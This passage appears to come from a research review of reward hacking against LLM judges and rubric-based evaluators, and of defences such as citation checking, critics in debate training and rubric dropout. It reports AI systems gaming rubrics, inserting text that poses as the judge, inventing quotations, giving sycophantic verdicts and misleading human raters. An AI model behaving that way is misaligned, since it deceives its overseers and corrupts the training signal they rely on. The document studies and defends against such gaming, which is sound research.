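Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't require a second judge. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probable the same answers were under the policy without the rubric. This difference shrinks as the policy learns to write such answers without the rubric. In all four runs, the difference closely followed the panel's score and reached its best value within 100 steps of the score's peak.

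### Problems that a better judge does not solve

A judge can apply a rubric correctly and still reward worse answers if the rubric leaves out something important. When the panel of three models used the rubric, it preferred the answers of the medical policy trained against the strong judge to the untrained model's on 85.8 percent of questions. Without the rubric, the panel preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4 percent. It judged the trained model's answers more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and far less concise.

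The rubrics explain much of this. About 90 percent of their weight was on criteria that an answer met by containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only about 9 percent was on criteria that required it to be correct or avoid a fault. During training, answers went from meeting 28 percent of the content criteria to meeting 43 percent, while the share they met of the criteria for correctness and avoiding faults fell slightly, from 52 to 50 percent. Answers grew longer and contained more false claims.

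The comparison without the rubric was not neutral either. The panel was told to count false claims and to prefer a short, accurate answer to a longer one with several mistakes. These standards are reasonable, but they favour the untrained model. HealthBench tends to favour the trained model, since about three quarters of its weight also rewards answers for what they include. Its higher scores for the policy trained against the strong judge therefore do not show whether the answers became better overall.

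Even when the standard is fixed, the result depends on who applies it. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses questions that call for a conclusion the supplied evidence does not support. One asks for the probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain outcomes of COVID-19, though the evidence gives no such figure. A rubric written by a language model gave full credit on one criterion for the answer "0.0%", as if a lack of trials proved that the drug had no effect. A model prompted to exploit the rubric gave this answer and scored 100, while an honest reply scored 36.

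Another model then checked each attacking answer against a list of permitted and prohibited claims. For the same 45 rubrics, answers and scores, the share of successful attacks was 33, 67 or 76 percent, depending only on how the researchers set up this check. Although the attacker was not trained, a gap between proxy and gold scores depends on the checking model in the same way.

### Whether the learned habits work on other receivers

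If a policy exploits a weakness of only one judge, a different judge should expose it. Cheng and You tested something close to this. They trained Llama 3.2 3B as the sender against a fixed receiver, Llama 3.1 8B, which rated its support for a claim on a seven-point scale. They then tested the trained sender on two other receivers. The table shows the average increase in support after one message and after three rounds of conversation, for a sender trained with PPO, a standard algorithm. Training with GRPO gave similar results.

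| Receiver | One message, untrained sender | One message, trained sender | Three rounds, untrained sender | Three rounds, trained sender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (used in training) | −0.01 | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.21 | 1.45 | 1.34 | 1.67 |

The effect of training carried over to both receivers not used in training. It was largest on Mistral, which even the untrained sender persuaded easily, and only 0.06 to 0.10 points on Qwen2.5. On the receiver used in training, a single message still had almost no effect. The sender did clearly better over three rounds, but DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model with no such training, raised the same receiver's support by 1.27 points.

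Cheng and You report that the sender's messages became more informative and better calibrated, and they conclude that it did not merely learn to exploit one receiver. The results fit this explanation, but they would look the same if the three receivers shared weaknesses. The claims were matters of opinion, so there was no correct answer or gold score to distinguish a better argument from a more effective trick.

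Developers who compare proxy and gold scores can miss a trick that works on both judges, because it leaves no gap between the scores. The self-praising model's good result on Arena-Hard suggests that some judges share weaknesses.

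## Whether machine evaluators are easier to persuade than people

If machine judges share weaknesses, developers might use people to catch what the machines miss. That works only if people are harder to mislead, or if different things mislead them. People and machine judges differ, for example, in how highly they rate jargon or machine-written product descriptions, but such differences don't show which of them accepts more wrong answers.

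### Lenient judges and discerning ones

A judge's susceptibility to a justification is how much more often it accepts wrong answers when the sender adds the justification. Any report of this number should also include how much more often the judge accepts right answers, because a justification can help it recognise them. Suppose two judges see only the doses in a set of dosage answers, and each accepts 60 percent of the right ones and 40 percent of the wrong ones. The table shows how they might respond once they also see the justifications.

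| | Right answers accepted (%) | Wrong answers accepted (%) | Accuracy if half of the answers are right (%) | Accuracy if 30 percent are right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either judge, dose only | 60 | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Judge A, with justifications | 80 | 60 | 60 | 52 |
| Judge B, with justifications | 80 | 40 | 70 | 66 |

Judge A has only become more lenient, and its susceptibility is 20 percentage points, while Judge B has become more discerning and has a susceptibility of zero. In most experiments, half of the claims are right. Judge A's accuracy stays at 60 percent under those conditions, so someone who measured only accuracy would conclude that the justifications had no effect on it.

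In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), people behaved much like Judge A. The 68 participants, half with mainstream and half with sceptical views on COVID-19, judged claims about the disease. In 448 sessions, GPT-4o argued over three rounds that a claim was true or that it was false, regardless of the facts, and the judge could ask it questions. When GPT-4o was wrong, the share of judges who agreed with it rose from 39.1 percent before the session to 62.6 percent afterwards. When it was right, the share rose from 61.9 to 83.9 percent. Susceptibility was 23.5 points and correct acceptance rose by 22 points, while overall accuracy hardly changed, from 61.4 to 60.0 percent.

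GPT-4o persuaded over 75 percent of the human judges who disagreed with it when it was right, and 51 percent when it was wrong. But most judges had started with the right answer, so 140 disagreed with it when it was wrong and only 83 when it was right. As a result, the gains and losses in accuracy roughly cancelled out.

Susceptibility is how a judge responds to one message. Exploitability is what a sender can achieve by trying many messages on the same judge and learning from the verdicts. The less susceptible of two judges can be the more exploitable one. Suppose a person accepts a wrong answer with a justification 20 percent of the time, and a frozen evaluator does so only 1 percent of the time. A sender with one attempt has a better chance with the person. But if the sender can try 300 justifications on the evaluator, and the attempts are independent, there is a 95 percent chance that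 at least one succeeds. The sender can then reuse whatever worked.

### When neither people nor models know the answer

A fair comparison between human and machine judges needs judges who know equally little. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) came close to this by asking about science-fiction stories that the judges could not read. The judges chose between the right answer and a tempting wrong one. The advocates were language models that could read the story, and a program marked which of their quotations came from it.

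Khan and colleagues tested both people and models as judges. Some judges heard a single advocate, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced this set-up, called consultancy, and found that human judges did better when two advocates argued for opposite answers.

| Help available | People, accuracy (%) | Model judges, accuracy (%) |
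|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 48 |
| One advocate | 78 | 54 |
| Two opposing advocates | 88 | 76 |

When a single advocate is right half of the time, accuracy depends only on the gap between correct acceptance c and false acceptance f:

accuracy = ½ + (c − f)/2.

When nobody contradicted the advocate, people sided with advocates who were right 56 percentage points more often than with those who were wrong, while model judges did so only 8 points more often. Debate raised the accuracy of both groups by 28 points compared with no help, so the models' weakness was specific to unopposed advocates.

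This is the clearest evidence that people are harder to mislead than models, but the models date from 2024 or earlier. The people were also better than average raters, because Khan and colleagues trained 30 and kept the 21 who agreed most with the others and explained their decisions best.

### When the models know more

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, gave the judges no hidden text. Their 100 questions cover ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well, and each offers a true and a false statement. For example, US policy in the 1970s either restricted an existing market for supersonic flight or only funded exploratory research into it. The study included 507 people and more than 75,000 decisions by language models.

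Each person first answered a general question about their beliefs, such as whether supersonic passenger aircraft had ever existed, then chose a statement and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The researchers balanced the groups so that roughly half the people held the false general belief. Each person then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, or questioned a single copy that defended one statement, and chose again. The researchers told participants not to look anything up.

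Among the 92 people in the main debate group, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent (p = .028 after correction for multiple tests). Among the 80 who heard one advocate, accuracy fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, a change that could easily be due to chance. Yet their average confidence rose from 57 to 73, compared with a rise from 58 to 68 after a debate.

The debate group started below 50 percent, so part of its improvement came from correcting a misconception. Its final score is modest, and a group that guessed would do at least as well about 9 percent of the time. Two other groups also read debates before discussing the question with others. Across all 324 people in the three groups, accuracy rose from 48.5 to 58.6 percent, which guessing would almost never produce.

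Models started from a very different position. The table shows their results in debates where the researchers did not instruct them to hold any belief. The last two columns are calculated from the numbers of changed answers.

| Judge | Right before (%) | Right after (%) | Right answers given up (%) | Wrong answers corrected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.30 | 57.61 | 10.5 | 35 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26 | 78.95 | 10.5 | 18 |
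| GPT-4o | 86.36 | 84.85 | 6.4 | 30 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85 | 90.40 | 1.2 | 43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.84 | 91.33 | 6.1 | 63 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93 | 95.96 | 0 | 43 |

Among the models, only GPT-5.2's change is statistically significant (p = .044). Claude Sonnet 4's fall narrowly misses the usual threshold (p = .068).

Debate raised people's accuracy and lowered Claude's because Claude started with many more right answers to lose, 85 percent compared with 41 percent. Both gave up the same share of their right answers, 10.5 percent. If people had started at 85 percent and changed their minds at the rates in the table, their accuracy would have fallen to 81.5 percent. If Claude had started at 41 percent, its accuracy would have risen to 47.5 percent. At the people's rates, debate raises accuracy only for a group that starts below 77 percent.

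People corrected a larger share of their wrong answers than Claude did, but this difference is hard to interpret. Claude had only 28 wrong answers, and a judge that knows most of a subject probably misses only the hardest or most misleading questions. A person who guessed has less reason to keep an answer. The correction rates may therefore depend on how much each judge knew at the start, so no adjustment of this kind can produce a fair ranking.

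Carro and colleagues tried to equalize the starting points by instructing models to hold either the true or the false general belief. With the false belief, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 13 percent of the time before a debate and 8 percent afterwards. GPT-5.2 fell from 17 to 6 percent, while Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 4 to 20 percent. People who really held the false belief rose from 20 to 44 percent, but with only 45 people, this increase was not statistically significant on its own.

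People appeared far more willing than the models to change their minds, but the models' prompt may explain some of the difference. It asked them both to answer authentically from the assigned perspective and to revise that perspective if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that kept its false belief may have found the debate unpersuasive, or it may have been following the instruction to answer from the assigned perspective.

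Much of what looks like persuasion in three small open models is a preference for whichever argument comes first. When not instructed to hold a belief, Llama 3.1 8B was right after 83 percent of debates in which the advocate of the true statement went first, but only 42 percent when that advocate went second. For Gemma 3 4B, the figures were 68 and 27 percent. Claude Sonnet 4 did not show this preference in the corresponding test with instructed beliefs.

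### Opposite rankings with a single advocate

Having a single advocate is closer to ordinary training, where an evaluator reads a justification and nobody argues against it. In that setting, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 84.4 to 76.6 percent (p = .041), while people's accuracy barely changed.

People, however, changed their answer more often than Claude did, in 34 of 80 sessions compared with 29 of 192. Among people, 18 changes went from right to wrong and 16 from wrong to right. For Claude, the numbers were 22 and 7. If the advocate was wrong in half of the sessions, susceptibility was at most 45 percentage points for people and 23 for Claude. These are upper limits, because people who were guessing might have changed their answers whatever the advocate argued, but people may still have been more susceptible than Claude.

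The formula for single advocates puts the three studies on one scale. The table gives the gap between correct and false acceptance, in percentage points. For measurements taken before the judge hears the advocate, "acceptance" means that the judge already holds the view the advocate will defend.

| Study | Judge | Gap without the advocate | Gap with the advocate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | People | 20 | 56 |
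| Khan and colleagues | Model judges | −4 | 8 |
| Rahman and colleagues | People | 23 | 21 |
| Carro and colleagues | People | 3 | −3 |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | 69 | 53 |

People told right advocates from wrong ones far better than models did on the story questions, but Claude did so far better than people on the technology questions. Much of this reversal is due to knowledge, since Claude had probably seen the relevant technology facts in training, while no model could know the stories. People could also rely on verified quotations in the story questions, whereas Carro and colleagues' participants had nothing to check an advocate's statements against, and questioning the advocate did not make up for that.

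Rahman and colleagues compared people and models as judges of debates about COVID-19. People were right 70.1 percent of the time, and models without special instructions 69.8 percent. Models instructed to imitate people with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5 percent, which shows how much a model's accuracy can depend on its prompt. Carro and colleagues also instructed models to hold beliefs but found no such benefit, and those models' final scores were close to the human ones.

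### Questions without a known answer

Evaluators also have to judge answers on which experts disagree, where nobody can count false acceptances. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, studied this problem using 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland, in which the real judges had been divided. Four language models wrote arguments for both sides, and 20 judge set-ups (models with different reasoning settings) decided who should win.

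If one advocate wins a share w of its contests against another, the judge's persuadability for that pair is

|w − ½|.

Each advocate argues either side at random, so the merits of the cases should cancel out. Averaged over all pairs, the stronger advocate won between 58 and 70 percent of the time, depending on the judge. In the most unequal pairings, it won between 63 and 90 percent of the time.

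A high value may reflect better legal arguments, which should win more often, or judges being swayed by good writing, and the measure cannot distinguish between the two. When Suttle and Lillis gave an advocate a summary of the arguments from the real case, it beat a copy of itself without the summary in all eight comparisons, mostly by a small margin. The content of the arguments therefore had some effect on the judges.

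Low persuadability is not necessarily a merit either. GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning had the lowest average persuadability, but reversing the order of the same two parties changed 58 percent of its verdicts. When it read only an argument against its initial view, it changed that view 82 percent of the time. It seemed hard to persuade because it could not tell strong arguments from weak ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro, with the larger of its two reasoning budgets, changed only 11 percent of its verdicts when the order was reversed and 7 percent after a one-sided argument, which looks much more like the behavior of a judge with stable views.

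Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also easier to persuade when the argument came as a user's objection to its earlier answer. A one-sided argument changed 55 percent of its verdicts when the prompt included that answer, compared with 11 percent when the model decided the case afresh. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy. An evaluator can face such objections if it lets the policy reply to its verdict, and scoring each answer from a fresh prompt avoids them.

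People did not decide these cases, so the experiment cannot show whether they are easier or harder to persuade than the models. It does show that human judgment can be an unreliable standard for comparison. Two law graduates read 180 pairs of arguments for the same side and picked the one more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed on 100 pairs, when about 90 would be expected by chance. Both graduates rated GPT-5.1 the best advocate, as the model judges did. The model judges also consistently ranked GPT-4o last, but neither graduate did.

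### Fabricated citations that passed human review

Specialists can also miss false support in their own field. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) analysed 100 fabricated citations in 53 papers that NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, accepted in 2025. Three to five expert reviewers had read each paper.

About two thirds of these citations were invented. Others listed real authors for papers they had not written, or gave a working link to an unrelated paper, which would satisfy a reviewer who clicked on it without comparing the titles. Two were very easy to spot. One listed its author as "Firstname Lastname" and included a note that the web address would follow.

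Ansari concludes that checking citations is not part of a reviewer's normal work. That is plausible, but his data cannot show how often reviewers miss fabricated citations. GPTZero, a company that sells detection software, found the citations by scanning 4,841 accepted papers. The scan excluded rejected papers, some of which may have been rejected because a reviewer noticed an invented source. Reviewers may also have noticed a suspicious reference in an accepted paper and thought it too minor to matter, since 49 of the 53 papers with fabricated citations contained only one or two. The data also cannot show whether the citations persuaded reviewers, because some reviewers may not have read the reference lists.

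The two failures are only loosely comparable, because the AI reviewers in *BadScientist* accepted papers whose research was entirely invented, while the human reviewers at NeurIPS accepted papers that may have been sound apart from a reference or two. Still, the NeurIPS case shows that people don't always check what they could, since a search for the title would have exposed most of the faulty citations.

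### Where the differences come from

The overall question breaks down into several narrower ones, and the evidence for them is uneven.

| Difference | Likely advantage | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the subject | Whoever knows more, often the model | Measured |
| Fatigue | Machine | Argued |
| Memory of past deception | People | Argued |
| Ability to ask and check | Depends on access and effort | Partly measured |
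| Independence of errors | People | Partly measured |
| Resistance to repeated trials | People | Measured in part for models, argued for people |

Fatigue makes a reviewer with a pile of papers read the last one less carefully, while a frozen evaluator applies the same function to every answer. NeurIPS received 21,575 submissions in 2025, and Ansari blames this volume for the lack of checking. Carro and colleagues' participants each judged only one question, and Rahman and colleagues' completed about seven or nine sessions of some 11 minutes under each arrangement. These workloads are light compared with a rater's, so the human results probably understate the effect of fatigue.

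The same designs do not measure one advantage that people have. Someone who discovers that an author invented a source will distrust that author's next citation, but a participant who sees only one question has no chance to learn this distrust. A frozen evaluator never learns it during training, though developers can add a record of past deceptions to an LLM judge's prompt.

Questions and checks seem to help only if they lead to evidence the advocate cannot fake. Among human judges with a single advocate, those who had verified quotations did best. A machine evaluator with a search tool could check every citation in every answer, which no human reviewer has time to do. Without such a tool, it has only the text, and a person who uses a web browser has the advantage.

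A group of judges is more reliable than its members when their errors are independent. If three judges each accept 30 percent of wrong answers and err independently, a majority vote accepts only 21.6 percent. If the judges are identical copies, the vote still accepts 30 percent, because any justification that deceives one of them deceives the other two.

Carro and colleagues' results point in this direction. When they combined the verdicts of three people by majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1 percent before the debate to 62.5 percent after it. For three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, it rose only from 50.5 to 53.8 percent, and seven copies did not do significantly better than three. The comparison is confounded because the researchers had instructed most of the copies in each panel to hold the same general belief, so the vote largely reproduced that belief.

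In one comparison, panels of seven AI judges discussed a question after a debate, and then each judge gave a final verdict. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 percent in panels drawn from five different models, but lowered it from 50.9 to 48.1 percent in panels of seven Claude copies. In the Claude panels, judges in the minority gave up a right answer more often than they corrected a wrong one, while the reverse was true in the mixed panels. The judges in the mixed panels also had varied personas, so the benefit may not come from the mix of models alone.

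People can make correlated errors too. If none of a paper's reviewers checks its references, five reviewers are no more likely than one to catch an invented source.

### Repeated attempts against the same judge

Khan and colleagues tested a limited way to exploit a judge's susceptibility to persuasion. A single advocate wrote several versions of its argument, and another model chose the one most likely to persuade. As the number of versions rose, advocates of wrong answers gained more than advocates of right ones, and the judge's accuracy fell. Testing the judge on one randomly chosen argument would therefore have overestimated its reliability against an advocate that could select its best argument.

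In their main tests, the model chose among 16 versions of each argument, but reinforcement learning can use far more attempts. In the citation example, it took about 9,400 answers to establish that a phrase raised acceptance from 36 to 38 percent. At 11 minutes per answer, the length of Rahman and colleagues' sessions, one person would need about 1,700 hours to judge them. A simple rating takes less time than a three-round conversation, but a person, unlike a frozen evaluator, might change standards along the way or notice the repeated phrase.

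Machine evaluators are more exposed than people in training, even where they are harder to fool with a single message. People are protected because their time is expensive and they can adapt, but a sender can get around both protections by practising on a reward model that has learned people's preferences. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) found that this kind of training made a model's wrong answers more convincing to people.

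## Ways to make a machine evaluator harder to mislead

People cannot read every answer in a training run, so developers have to strengthen the machine evaluator. They can check the policy's claims or give unchecked ones less weight. They can also add a critic, vary the criteria during training, or change how the judge reads an answer. Retraining and training on altered pairs, both discussed in earlier sections, are still useful, but retraining needs labels that the policy's style does not influence, and altered pairs work only for features that developers already suspect.

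### Checking claims against the text

A policy can write "I have checked the guideline" whether or not it has done so. If the evaluator requires it to quote the relevant sentence, and a program looks that sentence up in the guideline, the policy can support the claim only when the sentence exists. This moves the message from cheap talk towards verifiable disclosure.

A judge can apply the same test within an answer by quoting the passage that meets each criterion. Requiring these quotations cut the average score by about half when answers that merely claimed to satisfy their rubric were regraded.

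A matching quotation shows only that the words appear in the quoted text. The sentence about the dose may apply to patients with milder kidney disease, or the next paragraph may contradict it. A derivation that a judge quotes from the answer can also be wrong.

The policy can also choose what to quote. Suppose again that a published source supports the dose in 90 percent of right answers and 5 percent of wrong ones, so that a verified citation raises the evaluator's belief that the answer is right from 0.3 to 0.89. If the policy can search thousands of documents for any sentence that, out of context, seems to support its dose, it might find one for 60 percent of its wrong answers. Every quotation would pass the check, but the evaluator's belief should rise only to 0.39. To catch this, the evaluator has to read the surrounding page and the full search log, which takes much longer than matching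 a sentence.

Developers can save money by checking only a sample of citations. Suppose the evaluator gives 0.1 points for a citation and opens one citation in 20. For every invented citation it catches, 19 others gain 0.1 points each, so the penalty must exceed 1.9 points for inventing sources to lower the score on average. Training algorithms that rescale rewards within each group of answers weaken such rare, large penalties. Checking citations also disadvantages correct answers when no suitable source exists.

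### Giving a manipulable feature less weight

A feature that the evaluator cannot check may still carry some information. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) examines how much weight a decision-maker should give such a feature when people adapt to the decision rule, as websites do to a search engine's.

Their model carries over to an evaluator that scores answers by how well supported they look. Let η be an answer's true quality and γ the ease with which the policy can invent support on that question. Both have a variance of 1 and are unrelated. If the evaluator gives apparent support x a weight of β, the policy adds invented support in proportion to that weight:

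x = η + βγ.

The score is βx plus a constant that corrects for the average amount of invention. Its average squared error is

(1 − β)² + β⁴.

The first term is the loss from giving real quality differences too little credit, and the second is the loss from invented support. Before the policy had any reason to invent support, x equaled η, so the best weight for the old data is 1.

| Rule | Weight β | Average squared error | Weight that fits the new data |
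|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore apparent support | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Trust the old data | 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Retrain until the weight settles | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Commit to the best weight | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.74 |

With repeated retraining, the weight goes from 1 to 0.5, 0.8 and 0.61, and eventually settles at 0.68. There it fits the current data exactly, so lowering it slightly barely worsens the fit. But a lower weight makes the policy invent less, which makes apparent support a better guide to quality. The best weight is therefore below 0.68.

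A developer who gives apparent support a weight of 0.59 will be tempted to raise it. The low weight has kept invented support fairly rare, so in the new data apparent support deserves a weight of 0.74. Raising the weight would bring invented support back. Freezing the evaluator does a lot of damage in other settings, but it helps here because it prevents the developer from raising the weight.

In this example, commitment reduces the error by only 9 percent compared with retraining. Under commitment, an answer whose true quality is one point higher scores only 0.59 points more. The best weight depends on how easily the policy can invent support, which developers rarely know. It falls towards zero as invention becomes easier, as in the earlier citation example, where the best rule was to ignore citations that the policy could add freely.

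Frankel and Kartik also identify an exception to the advice to go below the old weight. If invention is slight and most common in poor answers, the best weight can exceed 1, although it always stays below any positive weight at which retraining would settle. Setting the weight is also difficult in practice, because a neural reward model has no single parameter for citations. Developers would have to measure the feature separately and adjust the score.

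### When commitment gains nothing

*Evidence Games* (Hart, Kremer and Perry, 2015) proves that a receiver gains nothing by committing to a reward rule in advance if the sender, here the policy, can withhold evidence but cannot fake it. The proof assumes that the sender always wants a higher reward, that the receiver wants to give the reward the sender deserves, and that the sender slightly prefers telling the whole truth.

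In their example, a dean wants to pay professors what they are worth. Half the professors have no evidence of their value and are worth 60 on average. A quarter have good news and are worth 90, and a quarter have bad news and are worth 30. Professors with good news show it and receive 90. The others show nothing, and the dean pays them their average value, (0.5 × 60 + 0.25 × 30) / 0.75 = 50.

The dean gains nothing by announcing a salary rule in advance. Professors would reveal bad news only if it paid at least as much as silence. But those with bad news are worth less than those with no evidence, so paying them more would move salaries further from what the professors are worth. The best rule pays both groups 50, the same salary they get when the dean doesn't commit to a rule.

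Commitment can help if some senders do not want the highest reward. In another of the paper's examples, a professor is equally likely to be worth 60 with no evidence or worth 30 with bad news. A professor with bad news wants a salary close to 50, because a higher one would bring unwelcome duties. Without commitment, the dean pays everyone 45. If the dean commits to paying 30 for bad news and 75 for silence, a professor with bad news reveals it, since 30 is closer to 50 than 75 is. Training always pushes a policy toward a higher score, so this exception does not apply to a policy in training.

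If the policy attaches pages from a search log that it cannot alter, developers therefore need only an evaluator that scores each page, and the absence of pages, according to what it implies about the answer. No special rule is needed. A frozen evaluator whose training data contained no strategic silence would still score silence incorrectly. In the dean's place, it would assign 60 to silence instead of 50.

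### Adding an opponent

An opponent can supply the facts and objections that a sender leaves out. In the running example of Bayesian persuasion, a single sender gets 60 percent of its answers accepted, although only 30 percent are right. If an opponent who wants rejections can also commit to a checking procedure, either side can fix acceptance at 30 percent by revealing the truth about every answer. Since the sender wants a higher rate and the opponent wants a lower one, no other rate can be an equilibrium.

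Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, analyse a user who can consult several AI systems, each with its own goals. They prove that the user can do about as well as she would with a perfectly aligned system if some weighted combination of the systems' goals is close to hers. For example, a doctor might consult models that each favour one company's drugs. If every company has a model, the biases cancel out.

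A debate over whether to accept an answer does not meet this condition. One side wants the answer accepted and the other wants it rejected, whatever the truth, so no combination of their goals depends on whether the answer is right. The result in the running case depends instead on each side's ability to prove the truth, which a critic that can only write text may lack.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested such a critic in full reinforcement learning. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics problems. The frozen judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a weaker model that solved 67 percent of the held-out problems on its own. The model being trained started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

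The same policy served as generator and critic. The generator wrote a solution, and the critic argued against one in at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the experiment. The judge then voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The generator's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was the remaining share. The researchers used the true answers only to measure the results, except in a comparison run.

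| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems (%) | Judge's reliability during training |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6 | Declined steadily |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7 | Stayed stable for much longer |
| True answers | 77.3 | No judge |

The critic closed 45 percent of the gap between the judge alone and the true answers, which is only about two percentage points. The more important result is that without a critic, accuracy fell after its peak while the judge's approval kept rising. Developers without an answer key would not know when to stop training, so a method that holds its accuracy is valuable even if its peak is only slightly higher.

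The generator's behavior explains much of the decline. Without a critic, it learned to insert comments posing as the judge or a critic. About 90 percent of its answers contained them 30 percent of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60 percent. The judge's written verdicts shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the generator did not learn to insert these comments, although it still took mathematical shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

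The critic learned to point out steps the generator had skipped, which often convinced the judge. It also quibbled about the wording of problems, but this rarely won a majority of the votes. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was correct, but later it hardly ever did, even when its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions. When a critic nearly always objects, the judge learns almost nothing from the fact that it objected, and can learn only from reasons it can check.

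In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic's objections grew much longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long text. Kenton and colleagues consider such exploitation of the judge the default outcome of debate training unless developers restrict the players. A word limit has a drawback, since some errors take more than 150 words to explain. Without an answer key, developers could easily notice a critic that wins every time, but not one that misleads the judge in a fifth of cases.

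The researchers also weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. The critic then routinely invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the generator had misread the problem, and the judge often believed it. A program that searched the solution for each quotation would have exposed the invented ones, but not the false claims about mathematics. Letting the generator reply to the critic raised this judge's accuracy close to what the stronger judge achieved with a critic and no reply.

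Wells and colleagues got a less encouraging result in 2026. Kenton and colleagues report that the experiment used a similar set-up with a Qwen3 model, and that the model's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections and reward hacking got worse. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the problems were too easy. The Qwen3 model could already solve most of them, and the experiment limited its reasoning to 768 tokens. No experiment has tested this explanation. The Gemini critic also raised spurious objections when it had no word limit or faced a weak judge, so the balance between critic and judge may matter as much as the difficulty of the problems.

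In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when a critic helps a judge, without training either one. On programming problems and abstract puzzles, a critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings and made no difference in the other two. The critic helped only when it was better at telling right answers from wrong ones than a judge that had read only the original argument, and when the judge treated the critic's position as a claim to verify instead of summarising it as testimony.

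Even a knowledgeable critic can have trouble convincing a judge. Kenton and colleagues trained a critic on true answers, and it learned to classify solutions accurately. But when they rewarded it for leading the frozen judge to the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. They suggest that the judge may be too hard to sway or its feedback too noisy.

Debate training is also slow, because the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter for stability and used only about half of each batch to train the generator to solve problems. A frozen critic would have been simpler, but in preliminary tests it did no better than no critic. All of these results come from math problems with checkable answers. A judge may find it much harder to separate sound objections from merely plausible ones in disputes about medical advice.

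### Varying or repairing the criteria

When a rubric is fixed, the policy can exploit the same weaknesses at every training step. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) randomly removes some of each rubric's criteria, with a new selection at each step. It scores all answers to the same question on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. The method needs no extra calls to the judge.

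Qwen3 models of three sizes were trained on medical and scientific questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much per token, provided the gold score every 20 steps. The table gives averages for steps 400 to 600 on separate test questions. The gap is the training judge's score minus the gold score, in percentage points.

| Model size | Criteria removed | Medical gold score (%) | Medical gap | Science gold score (%) | Science gap |
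|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | None | 28.2 | 40.3 | 50.4 | 37.2 |
| 8B | About 30% | 29.2 | 38.7 | 56.8 | 29.9 |
| 8B | About 50% | 30.1 | 38.4 | 57.4 | 29.5 |
| 4B | None | 23.2 | 46.9 | 41.6 | 46.6 |
| 4B | About 30% | 23.9 | 43.2 | 47.0 | 40.1 |
| 4B | About 50% | 26.2 | 44.4 | 43.7 | 43.2 |
| 1.7B | None | 16.3 | 50.0 | 34.4 | 48.1 |
| 1.7B | About 30% | 18.0 | 50.7 | 36.8 | 45.2 |
| 1.7B | About 50% | 16.3 | 52.5 | 37.8 | 43.9 |

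Dropout narrowed the gap in every case except the smallest model on medical questions. It had little effect on the best gold score a model reached, and mainly slowed the decline afterwards. On science questions, the 8B model's gold score had fallen 21.5 points from its peak by step 600 with the full rubric, and 16.4 points with half of the criteria removed. About three quarters of the decline therefore remained. Each result comes from a single training run.

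Dropout might slow reward hacking without stopping it. Suppose one answer leads its rivals by four points because of a single criterion, and another leads by four points because of four one-point criteria. If each criterion has an even chance of removal, both leads average two points, but the standard deviation is two points for the first answer and one for the second. A trick that satisfies one criterion therefore earns a less steady reward than a broadly better answer. But the trick still raises the average reward, so the policy can learn it.

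Random removal is also less effective when two criteria measure nearly the same thing, because removing half of the criteria eliminates both only about a quarter of the time. Yang, Guo and colleagues therefore removed similar criteria together, which raised the gold score further at every model size. Removing too many criteria does harm because the rest no longer cover every aspect of quality. On medical questions, the 8B model scored slightly worse with 60 percent of the criteria removed than with the full rubric.

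Removing rubric criteria, however many, does not correct a judge that gives false credit on the rest. A policy that wins points by claiming to have met the rubric could still do so with half the criteria removed. Dropout also did not teach the models to cite sources. On science questions, the gold judge scored the 4B and 8B models as meeting fewer than 1 percent of the citation criteria, with or without dropout.

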